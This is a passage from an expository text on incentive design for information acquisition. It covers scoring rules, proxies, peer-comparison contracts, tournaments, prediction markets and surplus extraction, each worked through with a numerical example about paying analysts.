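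An older alternative is to pay in lottery tickets, with the score setting the chance of winning a fixed prize. An agent who wants to win then behaves as if risk neutral, however risk-averse they are. Liu and Saona show that, for a particular rule that is optimal for a risk-neutral agent, replacing each ticket with the sum for which the risk-averse agent would sell it gives the optimal rule for that agent. This costs the principal less on average than the tickets, because a risk-averse agent would sell a ticket for less than its expected value, but the principal must again know θ.

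Risk aversion affects effort less predictably. Under the rule that pays 5 for a correct report, a risk-neutral analyst would give up at most 1.25 for accuracy 3/4. With mild risk aversion this maximum rises to about 1.32, because research makes the payment safer as well as larger on average. With extreme risk aversion it falls toward zero. An analyst who values a 50% chance of 5 at less than about 0.63 would not do the target research.

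With a risk-averse agent, heavy penalties no longer achieve the first best. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that such an agent will not supply any information at its first-best cost.

### Paying on a noisy substitute for the truth

Suppose the company's value won't be known for years, but next quarter's earnings will show up sooner and be either good or bad. The manager can pay the analyst if the report matches the earnings, either "up" with good earnings or "down" with bad earnings.

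Xia proves that with two states any such proxy is enough, however noisy, as long as it carries some information. But a noisier proxy costs the manager more. If earnings point the right way 70% of the time, a correct report agrees with them with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. To make a correct report worth 5 more than a wrong one, the manager has to pay 5 ÷ (0.7 − 0.3) = 12.5 for each agreement. The analyst also collects that sum 30% of the time after a mistake, and the expected payment doubles to 7.5.

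The table gives the payments that make a correct report worth 5 more than a wrong one in both states. Xia compares the middle two proxies.

| What the manager observes | Bad news before a fall | Good news before a rise | Pay for "down" and bad news | Pay for "up" and good news | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Balanced proxy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 7.50 |
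| Lopsided proxy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 21.67 | 11.67 | 8.83 |
| Barely informative proxy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 250 | 250 | 126.25 |

Limited liability makes the last row cost more than the whole decision is worth. A risk-neutral analyst who could pay a deposit would pay back the excess upfront.

Neither of Xia's two proxies is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense, so the lopsided one would be the better guide for some decisions. For paying an expert, however, the balanced one is cheaper whatever the expert has to learn and whatever learning costs. This is because the expert's incentive comes only from the difference in pay between a right and a wrong report, and anything paid regardless of the report is rent. With two states and two possible pieces of news, the better proxy for this purpose is the one whose two likelihood ratios are further apart. A likelihood ratio is how many times more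 probable a piece of news is in one state than in the other. The balanced proxy's ratios are 7/3 and 3/7, a gap of 1.90. The lopsided proxy's gap is 1.875 or 1.2, depending on which state's probability is the numerator.

With three or more states, noise can make some kinds of learning impossible to induce. We can write the proxy as a table with a row for each state and a column for each piece of news, where each entry is the probability of that news in that state. If the principal attaches a payment to each column, the agent's expected pay across the states is the sum of the columns weighted by those payments. The pay profiles that the principal can create this way form the table's column space. Xia proves that, under mild conditions on costs, the principal can induce a signal exactly when, for every pair of reports, the difference between the agent's marginal costs of learning lies in that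 space. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the space contains every profile and the principal can induce any feasible signal.

One of Xia's examples shows how this can fail. In it, a new product can turn out to be a failure, a modest success or a hit, and its early sales can be weak, medium or strong.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Modest success | 0.293 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
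| Hit | 0 | 0.414 | 0.586 |

The middle row is the average of the other two, so however the firm ties pay to sales, a consultant's expected pay if the product is a modest success is halfway between the expected pay for a failure and for a hit. The firm therefore can't reward a consultant for finding out that the product will be a modest success rather than being equally likely to be a failure or a hit.

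Xia assumes that the agent can learn about the proxy only by learning about the state. If the analyst can learn next quarter's earnings directly, a contract based on earnings will pay for a forecast of earnings rather than information about the state.

Some outcomes are also not worth paying a bonus for. In *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025), a junior investor studies a deal and recommends investing or passing, and the firm later sees the return even if it passed. In one example, the possible returns are 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for a bad deal, and those probabilities are reversed for a good one. With the running example's effort costs, the firm can pay 12.5 when "invest" is followed by a return of 2 or "pass" by a return of 0, at an expected cost of 6.25. Paying the same amount for a return of 1 as well would raise the expected cost to 8.75 and add no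 incentive, because a return of 1 is equally likely for both kinds of deal. In symmetric cases where higher returns are always stronger evidence of a good deal, Keppo and Li prove that the cheapest contract pays a single bonus, and only when an extreme return supports the recommendation. More generally, the cheapest contract needs at most two sizes of bonus.

If neither the truth nor a proxy will emerge on its own, the agent may still be able to find proof. In *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026), an expert with a private hunch about a yes-or-no question reports it, then chooses which answer to seek proof of and how hard to search. The expert can hide proof but can't forge it. Zou shows that the buyer should base payment only on proof, not on the reported hunch, although the hunch still helps the buyer decide. When searching is cheap, the buyer should reward proof of either answer equally. Experts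 then seek proof of the answer they already expect, and search so thoroughly that finding none is also informative. When searching is expensive, the buyer should reward proof of only one answer, even if the two matter equally. This avoids paying experts who favor the other answer for confirming what they already believed.

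## Paying several agents when the truth later comes out

A manager who learns the truth before payday can pay each of two analysts 5 for a correct report. Each analyst expects to earn 3.75, so the manager expects to spend 7.50 in total, compared with a first-best cost of 1.25. Making each analyst's pay also depend on the other's report saves no money if the signals are conditionally independent.

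### Why the state is enough

Suppose the manager pays an analyst only when both analysts turn out to be right. The colleague is right with probability 3/4 whether the value rises or falls, so the manager must raise the payment from 5 to 6.67 to keep a correct report worth 5 on average. Both analysts are right with probability 9/16, so the analyst's expected payment is still 9/16 × 6.67 = 3.75.

Cacciamani and colleagues prove the general result. Given the state, the odds of the other agents' signals don't depend on what an agent did, saw or reported. The principal can therefore replace any joint payment with its average over those signals, so that the payment depends only on the agent's own report and the state. Every plan open to the agent, honest or not, still earns the same on average. The theorem also covers schemes that send the agents secret, randomly chosen instructions about how hard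 to work. With separate payments, the principal can find the combination of instructions that leaves the most after paying everyone, and always use it.

Azrieli reaches the same conclusion in the yes-or-no model by treating the state as the report of an extra analyst who is honest and always right. The lowest average payment the principal can make to an agent with target effort e is then (0.5 + e)c′(e), where c′(e) is the marginal cost of effort. In the running example this is still 3.75, however many colleagues the analyst has.

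Joint payments cost the same on average here, but a 9/16 chance of 6.67 is riskier than a 3/4 chance of 5, which matters if the analyst dislikes risk. Another drawback is that each analyst's best effort depends on the other's. If the colleague does no work, a correct report is worth only 3.33 on average, and the analyst's best effort drops from 0.25 to about 0.17.

The analysts could also both write "up" without doing any research. Each would collect 6.67 half the time, for an average of 3.33, more than the 3.125 they net from honest work. Neither would gain by switching alone, because a colleague who always writes "up" is right only when the value rises. Under separate payments, always writing "up" earns an average of 2.50 whatever the colleague does, so honest work remains better.

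Cacciamani and colleagues argue for separate payments when the principal is unsure of the agents' costs or accuracies, mainly because each agent then faces their own decision problem and the principal can predict what they will choose. Joint payments create a game among the agents. If the principal has misjudged the costs and honest work is no longer an equilibrium, it may be hard to find the equilibria or tell which one the agents will play.

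### When the agents share their errors

The argument for separate payments fails if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, because another agent's report can then help distinguish an agent who worked but was unlucky from one who did nothing.

Cacciamani and colleagues prove this with an example in which a right decision is worth 1 to the principal and the two states are equally likely. The first agent can work at a cost of K, which is at most 1/24. The second can work at no cost and gets no pay. If both work, they see the same signal, which is right with probability 2/3. If only the first works, its signal is still right with probability 2/3, but the second's is a coin toss. If the first doesn't work, both signals are coin tosses.

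With separate payments, the principal pays the first agent for a correct report. With joint payments, the principal pays the first agent only if both reports are correct.

| | Separate payments | Joint payments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of earning the payment by working | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of earning it without working | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Smallest payment that makes work worthwhile | 6K | 12K/5 |
| Expected payment | 4K | 8K/5 |
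| What the principal nets if K = 1/24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Deciding without any reports also gives the principal 0.50, so at this cost the research is worth buying only with joint payments.

The original proof uses a more elaborate scheme. With probability 12K/5 it secretly asks both agents to work, and otherwise it asks only the first. It pays 1 when it has asked both and both are right. This also costs 8K/5, so the saving comes from comparing the signals, not from the random instructions. At K = 1/24, the random instructions only replace a payment of 0.1 with a payment of 1 that the agent is a tenth as likely to receive.

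The example doesn't quite fit its model, which assumes that what an agent learns depends only on that agent's own effort. In the example, a first agent who does nothing also makes the second agent's signal useless, and part of the saving comes from this.

A small change fixes the example. Suppose the first analyst studies an earnings statement that is misleading with probability 1/3. The second analyst can find out for free whether the statement is misleading, but not what it says. Separate payments to the first analyst still cost 4K. But once the truth is out, a manager who knows whether the statement was misleading can work out what it said, and pay the first analyst for reporting that accurately, even when the statement was misleading. An analyst who read the statement always earns the payment, and one who guesses earns it half the time. A payment of 2K is therefore enough, half the cost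 of separate payments.

These savings depend on the other agent working. In the original example, if the second agent stops working, the first agent's gain from working falls from K to K/5, which no longer covers the cost. The second agent earns nothing either way, so it has no particular reason to keep working. A small reward for correct reports would help, but it wouldn't rule out an equilibrium in which neither agent works.

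### Paying by rank

A tournament pays agents according to how they rank against one another. Suppose the manager offers a prize for the better of two reports and splits it if both are right or both are wrong. An analyst with accuracy p₁ whose colleague has accuracy p₂ wins, on average, a share of

1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/2

A correct report therefore earns half the prize more than a wrong one, so the prize has to be 10 to give the usual incentive of 5. The manager always pays the full 10, compared with an average of 7.50 under separate payments. The extra money goes to analysts who are both wrong. If the manager keeps the prize when both are wrong, a prize of 8 is enough, and the expected cost is 15/16 × 8 = 7.50.

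*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) uses a version for larger groups, which pays agents a fixed sum for each colleague they beat and half that sum for each tie. In the running example, this costs 5 per analyst, regardless of the number of analysts.

Tournaments do better than individual contracts when an unpredictable shock affects everyone's results and varies enough. Without such a shock, individual contracts do better. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) cites Green and Stokey for this comparison. If a market crash spoils every analyst's forecasts, for example, their ranking is a better guide to how hard each of them worked than their scores are.

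Zhang and Schoenebeck study online crowd work, in which a requester scores each worker's answers and turns the scores into money. If the scoring method rewards honesty, paying a fixed sum per point does too, but it can be very expensive. In one of their examples, full effort costs a worker $10 and earns 10 points on average, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9 points. The last tenth of the effort costs $1 and adds only 0.1 points, so to get full effort the requester has to pay $10 per point, or $100 for work that costs the worker $10. Deducting $90 from everyone would remove the excess, but workers who score zero would then owe money, which limited liability forbids.

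Paying by rank can be much cheaper because a worker gets nothing for points that everyone earns. Zhang and Schoenebeck assume that the scores have normally distributed noise and the workers are alike. In a large enough crowd, a little extra effort then raises the chance of finishing first more than the chance of any other rank. If the workers are risk neutral, the cheapest way to motivate them is therefore to give everything to the winner. The prize equals the marginal cost of effort divided by how much a unit of effort adds to the chance of winning.

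That prize may be too small to attract anyone. If ten workers each do work that costs them $10 for a single prize of $80, each loses $2 on average. A larger prize would make them work harder than the requester wants. The requester can instead divide $100 equally among several winners, which weakens the incentive enough to keep effort at the target. The workers' expected pay then just covers their costs, leaving them no rent.

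A requester who knew how the scores would be distributed could achieve much the same as a tournament by paying each agent based only on their own score. In a large crowd, finishing in the top tenth is nearly the same as scoring above some fixed level, so a bonus for reaching that level would give a similar incentive. The tournament therefore has an advantage over pay per point, but not over every scheme that pays agents separately.

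There should be more winners when workers dislike risk or losses. Zhang and Schoenebeck find that when workers feel a loss especially strongly if their pay doesn't cover their effort, the cheapest scheme has three levels of pay. The top worker gets a bonus, those in the middle get exactly enough to cover their effort, and those at the bottom get nothing.

Payment by rank can also make dishonesty profitable. Suppose two analysts each believe, after seeing their signals, that the more likely outcome has probability 3/4. The manager scores their forecasts with the quadratic rule, with a maximum score of 5, and gives a prize to the higher score. If both are honest, each wins half the prize on average. An analyst who instead claims to be certain lowers their expected score from 4.06 to 3.75. But they beat an honest colleague whenever the claim is right, which happens with probability 3/4.

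Zhang and Schoenebeck's remedy is to add random noise to every score before ranking them. With enough noise, a small difference in score changes the chance of winning roughly in proportion to its size, so maximizing the expected score is again the best way to win. They prove that this works for a winner-take-all prize when the scores are normally distributed. The idea comes from Witkowski and colleagues, who proposed choosing the winner of a forecasting contest by a lottery weighted toward accurate forecasters. Because noise also reduces how much effort improves an agent's chance of winning, the prizes have to grow. In simulations based on data from real workers, paying by rank was still much cheaper than paying per point, even with the noise.

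*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) instead uses scoring methods that give an honest report at least as good a chance as any other report of reaching each possible score level. This is a stronger guarantee than giving honest reports the highest average score, and it lets the principal pay a bonus for passing a threshold without giving anyone a reason to lie. Scoring a yes-or-no report as right or wrong provides this guarantee because there are only two possible scores.

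### Prediction markets

The lecture notes for *NETS 412*, a University of Pennsylvania course on algorithmic game theory, point out that a principal who scores every expert separately may also pay many times for the same information. The principal then has to combine the forecasts, which may itself take expertise.

Robin Hanson proposed in 2003 to approach the agents one after another instead. The principal posts an opening forecast. Each agent in turn sees the current forecast, may replace it with a new one, and later receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. This is a prediction market run by a scoring rule. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the principal pays in total only the last forecast's score minus the first's. The market also combines the agents' information automatically, as *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) notes,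 whereas someone who collects separate forecasts must often resort to averaging them.

Suppose the manager starts the forecast at 1/2 and uses the quadratic rule with a cap of 10. The first analyst sees "up" and moves the forecast to 3/4. The second then moves it to 9/10 after an "up" signal or back to 1/2 after a "down" signal.

| Move | Payment if the value rises | Payment if it falls |
|---|---|---|
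| First analyst, from 1/2 to 3/4 | 1.875 | −3.125 |
| Second analyst, from 3/4 to 9/10 | 0.525 | −2.475 |
| Second analyst, from 3/4 to 1/2 | −1.875 | 3.125 |

The first analyst expects 0.625 from this and the second expects 0.375. The manager therefore spends 1.00 on average, and never more than 2.50.

Bloedel and Segal (2023), in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, prove that prediction markets reach the first best if the agents are risk neutral. Their principal wants to obtain certain information about a common state as cheaply as possible. Payments can depend on the reports and the state, and the scheme can run over several rounds. The agents choose what to learn and how much. The main restriction is that the cost of learning must equal the average increase in some fixed convex function of the agent's belief as that belief moves from prior to posterior.

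The information gain under a proper scoring rule has the same form, so the principal can choose a rule whose curve rises as steeply as the cost curve. The reward for learning then matches its cost whatever the agent's initial belief. In the running example, the cost curve is 10(q − 1/2)², and the quadratic rule with a cap of 10 matches it. The first analyst's expected payment of 0.625 just covers the cost of the research. For an analyst who starts with a belief of 3/4, a signal of accuracy 3/4 costs 0.375 under the same curve, which is again the expected payment from the market.

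The total of 1.00 is less than the 1.25 that two analysts would spend working separately from an even prior. The saving comes from telling the second analyst what the first found, which makes the second signal cheaper under Bloedel and Segal's assumption but may not in practice. If the research takes a week with the company's accounts whatever the analyst already believes, it still costs 0.625, and a payment of 0.375 won't cover that.

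The market also needs agents who can cover their losses, and the first analyst could lose 3.125. With limited liability, the manager would have to give the analyst that much to trade with, and the expected cost of the first report would return to 3.75.

Open markets also have a timing problem. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) considers agents who can all discover the same fact. Only the first to report it changes the forecast, so only the first earns anything. All of them therefore spend effort on being first, and in one version of the model this effort uses up the entire social value of the information.

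Agents may also delay reporting. The analyst who knows only whether the earnings statement is misleading has nothing to trade on until someone reports what the statement says, because until then that knowledge doesn't change the probability of a rise. This analyst should therefore wait. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* says that attempts to combine information fail because forecasts can't express what the agents know, and it suggests adding more things to trade. A second market on whether the statement is misleading would let this analyst report at once.

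Risk aversion is harder to deal with. Bloedel and Segal prove that if the agents are risk averse, no scheme comes close to the first-best cost, even with very many agents who each contribute a little.

This is surprising, because sharing a risk among many people usually reduces the total compensation they want for bearing it. The compensation someone wants for a small gamble is roughly proportional to its variance. If a hundred people share a gamble equally, each takes a hundredth of the stake and a ten-thousandth of the variance, so together they want about a hundredth of what one person would want for taking the whole gamble.

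Sharing research doesn't reduce the risk in this way. In the market above, moving the forecast by 0.25 costs the first analyst 0.625 in effort and creates a gap of 5 between the payments for being right and wrong. Suppose instead that a hundred analysts each move the forecast by 0.025. The cost is proportional to the square of the movement, so each spends 0.00625 and the total is still 0.625. The gap is proportional to the movement itself, so each analyst faces a gap of 0.5, and a smaller gap would not make the effort worthwhile. As long as the forecast stays near even odds, each bears about a hundredth of the original variance, so the total compensation for risk across all hundred analysts hardly changes.

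If the manager could see the analysts' effort, a flat fee would remove the risk. If the manager could see their beliefs, it would be enough to pay 0.625 to an analyst whose belief moved from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, whatever then happened to the company. When beliefs are hidden, an analyst could collect that fee by inventing a belief, so the manager has to make the payment depend on the outcome, which exposes the analyst to risk. In a 2024 version of the paper, Bloedel and Segal show that, under broad conditions, the extra cost arises only when both effort and beliefs are hidden.

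## Paying several agents when the truth never comes out

Suppose the manager hires only one analyst and will never learn whether the value rose or fell. The payment can then depend only on what the analyst writes. If one report pays more, the analyst will write that one, and if both pay the same, the choice of report doesn't affect the fee. Either way, the analyst has no reason to do any research.

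Motivating research is difficult because the manager can't check the report against the signal. With an 80% prior of a rise, an analyst with effort e sees "up" with probability 0.5 + 0.6e, because a more accurate signal points more often to the more likely state. As Azrieli notes, a principal who could see the signal could motivate a single agent by paying for "up" signals. In this example, paying 8.33 for each one would produce the target effort. If the manager sees only the report, the analyst could collect the 8.33 by reporting "up" without doing any research.

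### A colleague's report in place of the truth

With a second analyst, the manager can compare the first analyst's report with a colleague's. If the colleague works at the target effort and reports honestly, the colleague's report is a noisy proxy for the truth, like the early sales figures in Xia's example. A correct report matches it with probability 3/4 and a wrong one with probability 1/4. To make a correct report worth 5 more than a wrong one, the manager has to pay 5 ÷ (3/4 − 1/4) = 10 for a match.

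The two reports match with probability 5/8, so each analyst expects to be paid 6.25. If the truth came out before payday, each would expect 3.75. The effort costs each analyst 0.625, which leaves a rent of 5.625. The manager expects to pay the two analysts 12.50 in total.

The price depends on how good the colleague is. With an even prior and efforts e₁ and e₂, the lowest expected payment to the first analyst is

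c′(e₁) × (1/(4e₂) + e₁)

where c′(e₁) is 5 at the target. A colleague who is always right brings the payment down to 3.75, as if the state were contractible. A colleague with accuracy 0.6 raises it to 13.75. If the colleague does nothing, no payment is large enough, so at least two agents have to work.

Unlike sales figures, a colleague's effort depends on the contract. If the colleague chooses effort e₂, an extra unit of the first analyst's effort raises expected pay by 20e₂ and costs 20e₁, so the first analyst does best by choosing the same effort as the colleague. Paying 10 for a match therefore supports any common effort from 0 to 0.5, not only the target.

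This happens because marginal cost in the running example is a straight line. For an even prior, Azrieli proves that the target is the only equilibrium with honest reports and positive efforts if marginal cost is strictly concave. With two or three agents, the same is true if marginal cost is strictly convex and starts from zero. For example, if marginal cost were 80e² instead of 20e, 0.25 would be the only such equilibrium. The equilibrium in which both analysts write "up" without doing any research remains in every case.

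### The cheapest contract

To find the cheapest contract, Azrieli lets the payment to each agent depend in any way on the full list of reports, as long as it is never negative. Write x(up, down) for what the first analyst gets after reporting "up" when the colleague reports "down". With two analysts and an even prior, the three conditions that rule out every deviation become:

1. The target must be the best effort for an honest analyst: e₂ × [x(up, up) + x(down, down) − x(up, down) − x(down, up)] = c′(e₁).
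2. Honest work must net at least as much as doing nothing and always writing "up", which earns ½[x(up, up) + x(up, down)].
3. Honest work must net at least as much as doing nothing and always writing "down", which earns ½[x(down, up) + x(down, down)].

The only other reporting rule is to reverse the signal. Suppose an analyst works at the target effort, then tosses a coin to decide whether to report the signal or its opposite. That report is no better than a guess, so a guess made without effort earns the average of what honest and reversed reports earn. The first condition ensures that honest work beats guessing without effort, so it also beats reversing the signal.

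The first condition also gives the lowest possible cost. Each unit that the manager promises for two "up" reports costs 5/16 on average, because that is how often both analysts report "up". The same unit adds 1/4 to the marginal reward for effort, so each unit of marginal reward costs 5/16 ÷ 1/4 = 1.25. Promises for two "down" reports cost the same. Promises for mismatched reports cost money and reduce the marginal reward. The manager needs a marginal reward of 5, so the expected payment can't be less than 6.25.

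Many contracts reach this minimum, and some of them fail the other two conditions.

| Pay if both report "up" | Pay if both report "down" | Honest work, net of effort | No work, always "up" | No work, always "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5.625 | 10 | 0 |
| 11.25 | 8.75 | 5.625 | 5.625 | 4.375 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.625 | 5 | 5 |

All three contracts cost 6.25 and satisfy the first condition. Under the contract that pays 20 for two "up" reports, an agent who reports "up" without doing the work earns almost twice as much as one who works and reports honestly. The contract that pays 11.25 and 8.75, which comes from Azrieli's general formula, is the most lopsided one the manager can use.

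Azrieli's theorem guarantees that, for any number of agents and any prior, there is a cheapest contract that pays an agent only when all the reports are the same. Suppose the manager has three analysts at the target effort and an even prior. Paying each of them 10 for matching one colleague would still cost an expected 6.25 per analyst. But when the two colleagues disagree, their reports cancel out and give no information about the state, so any money paid then is wasted. Paying 10 only when all three agree gives the same incentive and costs 4.375 per analyst, because all three agree with probability 7/16. With more colleagues, the expected payment to each analyst falls toward 3.75, the expected payment when the truth is known.

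### When one answer is likelier

The contract that pays 10 for any match fails when the prior is uneven. If the prior probability of a rise is 80%, an analyst who sees "down" thinks the colleague will report "up" with probability 0.54, and so expects 5.36 from reporting "up" and 4.64 from reporting "down". An analyst who skips the research and always reports "up" expects 6.50, compared with 5.625 for honest work.

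The manager therefore has to pay more for the rarer match. The table applies Azrieli's formula to two analysts at the target effort.

| Prior probability of a rise | Pay if both report "up" | Pay if both report "down" | Expected pay per analyst | Expected pay if signals were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 80% | 10.55 | 16.02 | 7.48 | 4.20 |
| 90% | 14.58 | 29.86 | 10.83 | 3.94 |
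| 95% | 23.68 | 57.89 | 17.80 | 3.84 |

The last column falls because a manager who could see the signals would pay only when both were "up", and harder work makes that more likely. If the truth came out before the analysts were paid, each would cost 3.75 at every prior. Peer comparison is therefore most expensive when the manager already has a strong opinion, which is also when a single moderately accurate report may not change the decision.

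The manager and the analysts may also start with different opinions. An analyst's incentives depend only on the analyst's own prior, while the manager's expected bill depends on the manager's prior. Suppose the analysts think the odds are even and the manager thinks a rise has probability 90%. The manager then expects two "up" reports far more often than two "down" reports, so the cheapest choice is to pay each analyst 8.75 when both report "up" and 11.25 when both report "down". The manager expects this to cost 5.75 per analyst, compared with 6.25 for equal payments.

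When agents are risk averse, the cheapest contract no longer always requires everyone to agree. Given the colleagues' reports, it pays an agent for at most one of the two possible reports, because if it paid for both, the principal could reduce both payments while keeping the difference in utility between them. A manager with two analysts would still pay only when their reports match, but a manager with five would typically also pay an analyst something for agreeing with three of the four colleagues. Azrieli describes this as insuring agents against their colleagues' wrong signals while leaving them exposed to their own.

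### Different but related questions

Principals often hire several agents because each knows about a different part of the problem. One analyst might study a company's sales and the other its costs. Their reports can still check each other if good news about one tends to come with good news about the other. Azrieli extends the model to this case, with two yes-or-no questions whose answers are each equally likely. In the running example, the costs are:

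| Probability that the two answers are the same | Pay for a match | Expected pay per analyst | Net gain from honest work | Net gain from always writing "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6.25 | 5.625 | 5 |
| 75% | 20 | 11.25 | 10.625 | 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 26.25 | 25.625 | 25 |
| 51% | 500 | 251.25 | 250.625 | 250 |

As the questions become unrelated, the manager's cost grows without limit, while the advantage of honest work stays at only 0.625.

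Ichihashi and colleagues build a model of research teams around this problem. Each task is a point on a line, and each point has one of two answers. Random shocks occur along the line at rate λ, and each shock redraws the answer. Two tasks at distance d then have the same answer with probability ½(1 + e^(−λd)). If the analysts' questions were related in this way, the payment for a match would be 10 × e^(λd).

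Spreading the tasks out makes the reports more useful but makes checking them more expensive. Ichihashi and colleagues find that when the contracts must leave agents no choice but to work, the principal sets the tasks closer together than would be best for learning, and closer to the principal's own area of expertise.

Occasional secret checks relax this trade-off. In Ichihashi and colleagues' scheme, the principal usually spreads the agents out but sometimes secretly places two of them near each other, and promises a large bonus for those occasions. Since agents can't tell when a colleague is nearby, they have a reason to work every time.

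Azrieli mentions a similar scheme for agents who study the same question. Suppose the manager secretly asks the second analyst to work only one time in ten, and on those occasions pays the first analyst 100 and the second 10 if their reports match. The first still expects 6.25, and the second now costs 0.625 on average, so the total falls from 12.50 to 6.875. With an even prior, the manager still chooses as well between buying and staying out, because the second report doesn't improve that decision. But the rarer the checks, the larger the prize has to be, and the less a risk-averse analyst will value the same expected pay.

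### Which research a principal can induce at all

In the yes-or-no model, the principal can induce any positive effort levels short of perfect accuracy, as long as at least two agents work. With more complicated questions, no payment can induce some kinds of research, as can also happen when the principal pays on a noisy proxy. This is because payments can depend only on the reports. If two of an agent's plans produce the same joint pattern of reports with the other agents, every contract pays the same for both, and the agent picks the one that takes less effort.

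Suppose a new product is equally likely to be a failure, a modest success or a hit. A firm wants one consultant to find out which, and its one other consultant can tell only whether the product will be a hit. The first consultant can do the same limited research and, if the product won't be a hit, toss a coin between "failure" and "modest success". Each pair of reports is then as likely as it would be after full research, so the firm can't use the reports to pay more for full research.

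*Delegated expertise* (Azrieli, 2022) characterizes the combinations of signals that a principal can induce by comparing agents' reports. If the principal can induce one combination, they can also induce any combination of more informative signals, though it may cost more. When a colleague's signal improves, the principal can add noise to the colleague's report before calculating the agent's pay, which recreates the old contract. The same reasoning underlies Blackwell's ranking of signals. The theorem also covers improvements in the agent's own signal.

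### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Peer prediction, an earlier approach than Azrieli's, starts from proper scoring rules rather than the cost of the contract. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for ratings of products and sellers, where there may be no objective outcome to check. They point out that paying raters to agree would suppress complaints, because someone who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one.

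Their method pairs each rater with a reference rater and works in three steps:

1. The rater reports a signal, such as "good" or "bad".
2. The center that collects the ratings calculates how likely each possible report by the reference rater is, given that signal.
3. The center scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the reference rater's actual report as the outcome.

With an 80% prior, an analyst's "up" report becomes a forecast that the colleague will report "up" with probability 0.71, and a "down" report becomes a forecast of 0.54. The product-rating example in Miller and colleagues happens to give the same two probabilities. An analyst who sees "down" believes the colleague will report "up" with probability 0.54. Under the quadratic rule with a cap of 10, an honest report earns this analyst 7.51 on average and a false "up" earns 7.20. The colleague is still more likely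 to report "up", but the forecast from a "down" report already includes that probability, so the analyst gains nothing by misreporting.

The method works only if different signals lead a rater to different beliefs about the reference rater's report. Miller and colleagues call this stochastic relevance, and show that when raters observe the same product, it fails only by coincidence. The raters don't have to calculate anything, but the center has to know the prior and the accuracy of the signals. Each rater must also expect the reference rater to report honestly.

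Multiplying all the scores by a constant preserves the incentive to report honestly and increases the reward for effort. At the 80% prior, the quadratic rule produces the target effort when its cap is about 80.87, and the analyst's expected payment is then 63.04. The analyst would receive most of this whatever they reported, so the manager can again deduct that part. For each possible report by the colleague, the deduction is the smaller of the two payments the analyst could receive. After the deduction, the analyst receives 10.70 when both report "up" and 17.73 when both report "down". The expected payment falls to 7.83, close to the minimum of 7.48. With an even prior, the same procedure pays exactly 10 for a match.

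If payments can be negative and there are at least three raters, the center can also run the scheme without spending anything. Each rater receives their own score and pays the score of another rater, chosen so that the payer's report affects neither that score nor the forecast behind it. On average, equally informed raters then break even before counting their effort, so they need some other reason to take part. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting deposits in advance or excluding people who refuse to pay. On a website that pays in reputation points, the center can subtract points.

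Raters can also report in sequence, so that later ones learn from earlier ones. The center scores each rater against the next, using a forecast based on all the reports so far. The last rater has no reason to be honest because nobody reports afterward. The rater before then has no honest report to be scored against, and so loses the reason to be honest too, and so on back to the first rater. To prevent this, the center can keep the last three reports secret until all three are in, and score those raters against one another in a circle.

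### Taking back the rent

As with a single analyst, an upfront charge would take back the rent if limited liability didn't forbid it. With a charge of 5.625 and a payment of 10 for a match, an analyst would net 4.375 after a match and lose 5.625 after a mismatch, for an average net payment of 0.625.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that a seller who doesn't know what bidders are willing to pay can earn as much on average as one who does, if the bidders have information about one another and the auction is well designed. They also give the exact conditions under which this is possible.

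The technique is to make people bet on one another's information. Suppose two analysts with an even prior receive signals of accuracy 3/4 for free. Anyone who reports "up" must accept a bet that wins 3 if the colleague also reports "up" and loses 5 otherwise. An analyst who saw "up" expects a match with probability 5/8, so the bet's expected value is 5/8 × 3 − 3/8 × 5 = 0. An analyst who saw "down" expects a match with probability only 3/8, so falsely reporting "up" loses 2 on average. The manager can multiply the stakes to make lying as costly as necessary, and honest analysts will still break even on average.

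The stakes matter more when information is costly. Bets of 3.75 against 6.25, with a fee of 0.625, reproduce the contract above and lead to the target effort. If the manager doubles the stakes to discourage lying, the analyst works until the signal is always right. So a manager who wants the target effort has to know what effort costs.

Bikhchandani and Obara (2011), in *Mechanism Design with Information Acquisition*, look for bets that avoid this problem. Their agents can secretly buy more signals before deciding whether to take part. A robust lottery is a menu of bets, one for each report, in which the honest choice is worth zero on average, whatever further research would reveal, and every other choice is worth less than zero. The principal can then raise the stakes freely without encouraging extra research. Such menus typically exist if the number of findings an agent could ever have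 is no greater than either the number of states or the number of possible combinations of the others' signals.

The running example fails this test because the colleague can send only two reports. More research can raise or lower an analyst's confidence in a match, and a bet on two outcomes can't have an expected value of zero at more than one probability unless it always pays zero.

Bikhchandani and Obara also show how to give an agent the principal's stake in a decision when nobody will observe the state. Suppose the manager will follow one analyst's report and wants that analyst to gain 100 from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one, but can check the report only against that of a colleague who is right 3/4 of the time. The manager can pay the analyst 150 if the colleague's report supports the decision and charge 50 if it doesn't. The analyst then earns an average of 3/4 × 150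 − 1/4 × 50 = 100 from a right decision and 1/4 × 150 − 3/4 × 50 = 0 from a wrong one, and so values accuracy exactly as the manager does. Bikhchandani and Obara prove that such payments can almost always be constructed when the other agents' signals have at least as many possible combinations as there are states.

Bikhchandani (2010), in *Information acquisition and full surplus extraction*, points out that such bets also give agents a reason to find out what the others know. An analyst who discovers what the colleague will write can win the 3-against-5 bet every time without studying the company. The same discovery is worth 10 under the contract that pays for a match.

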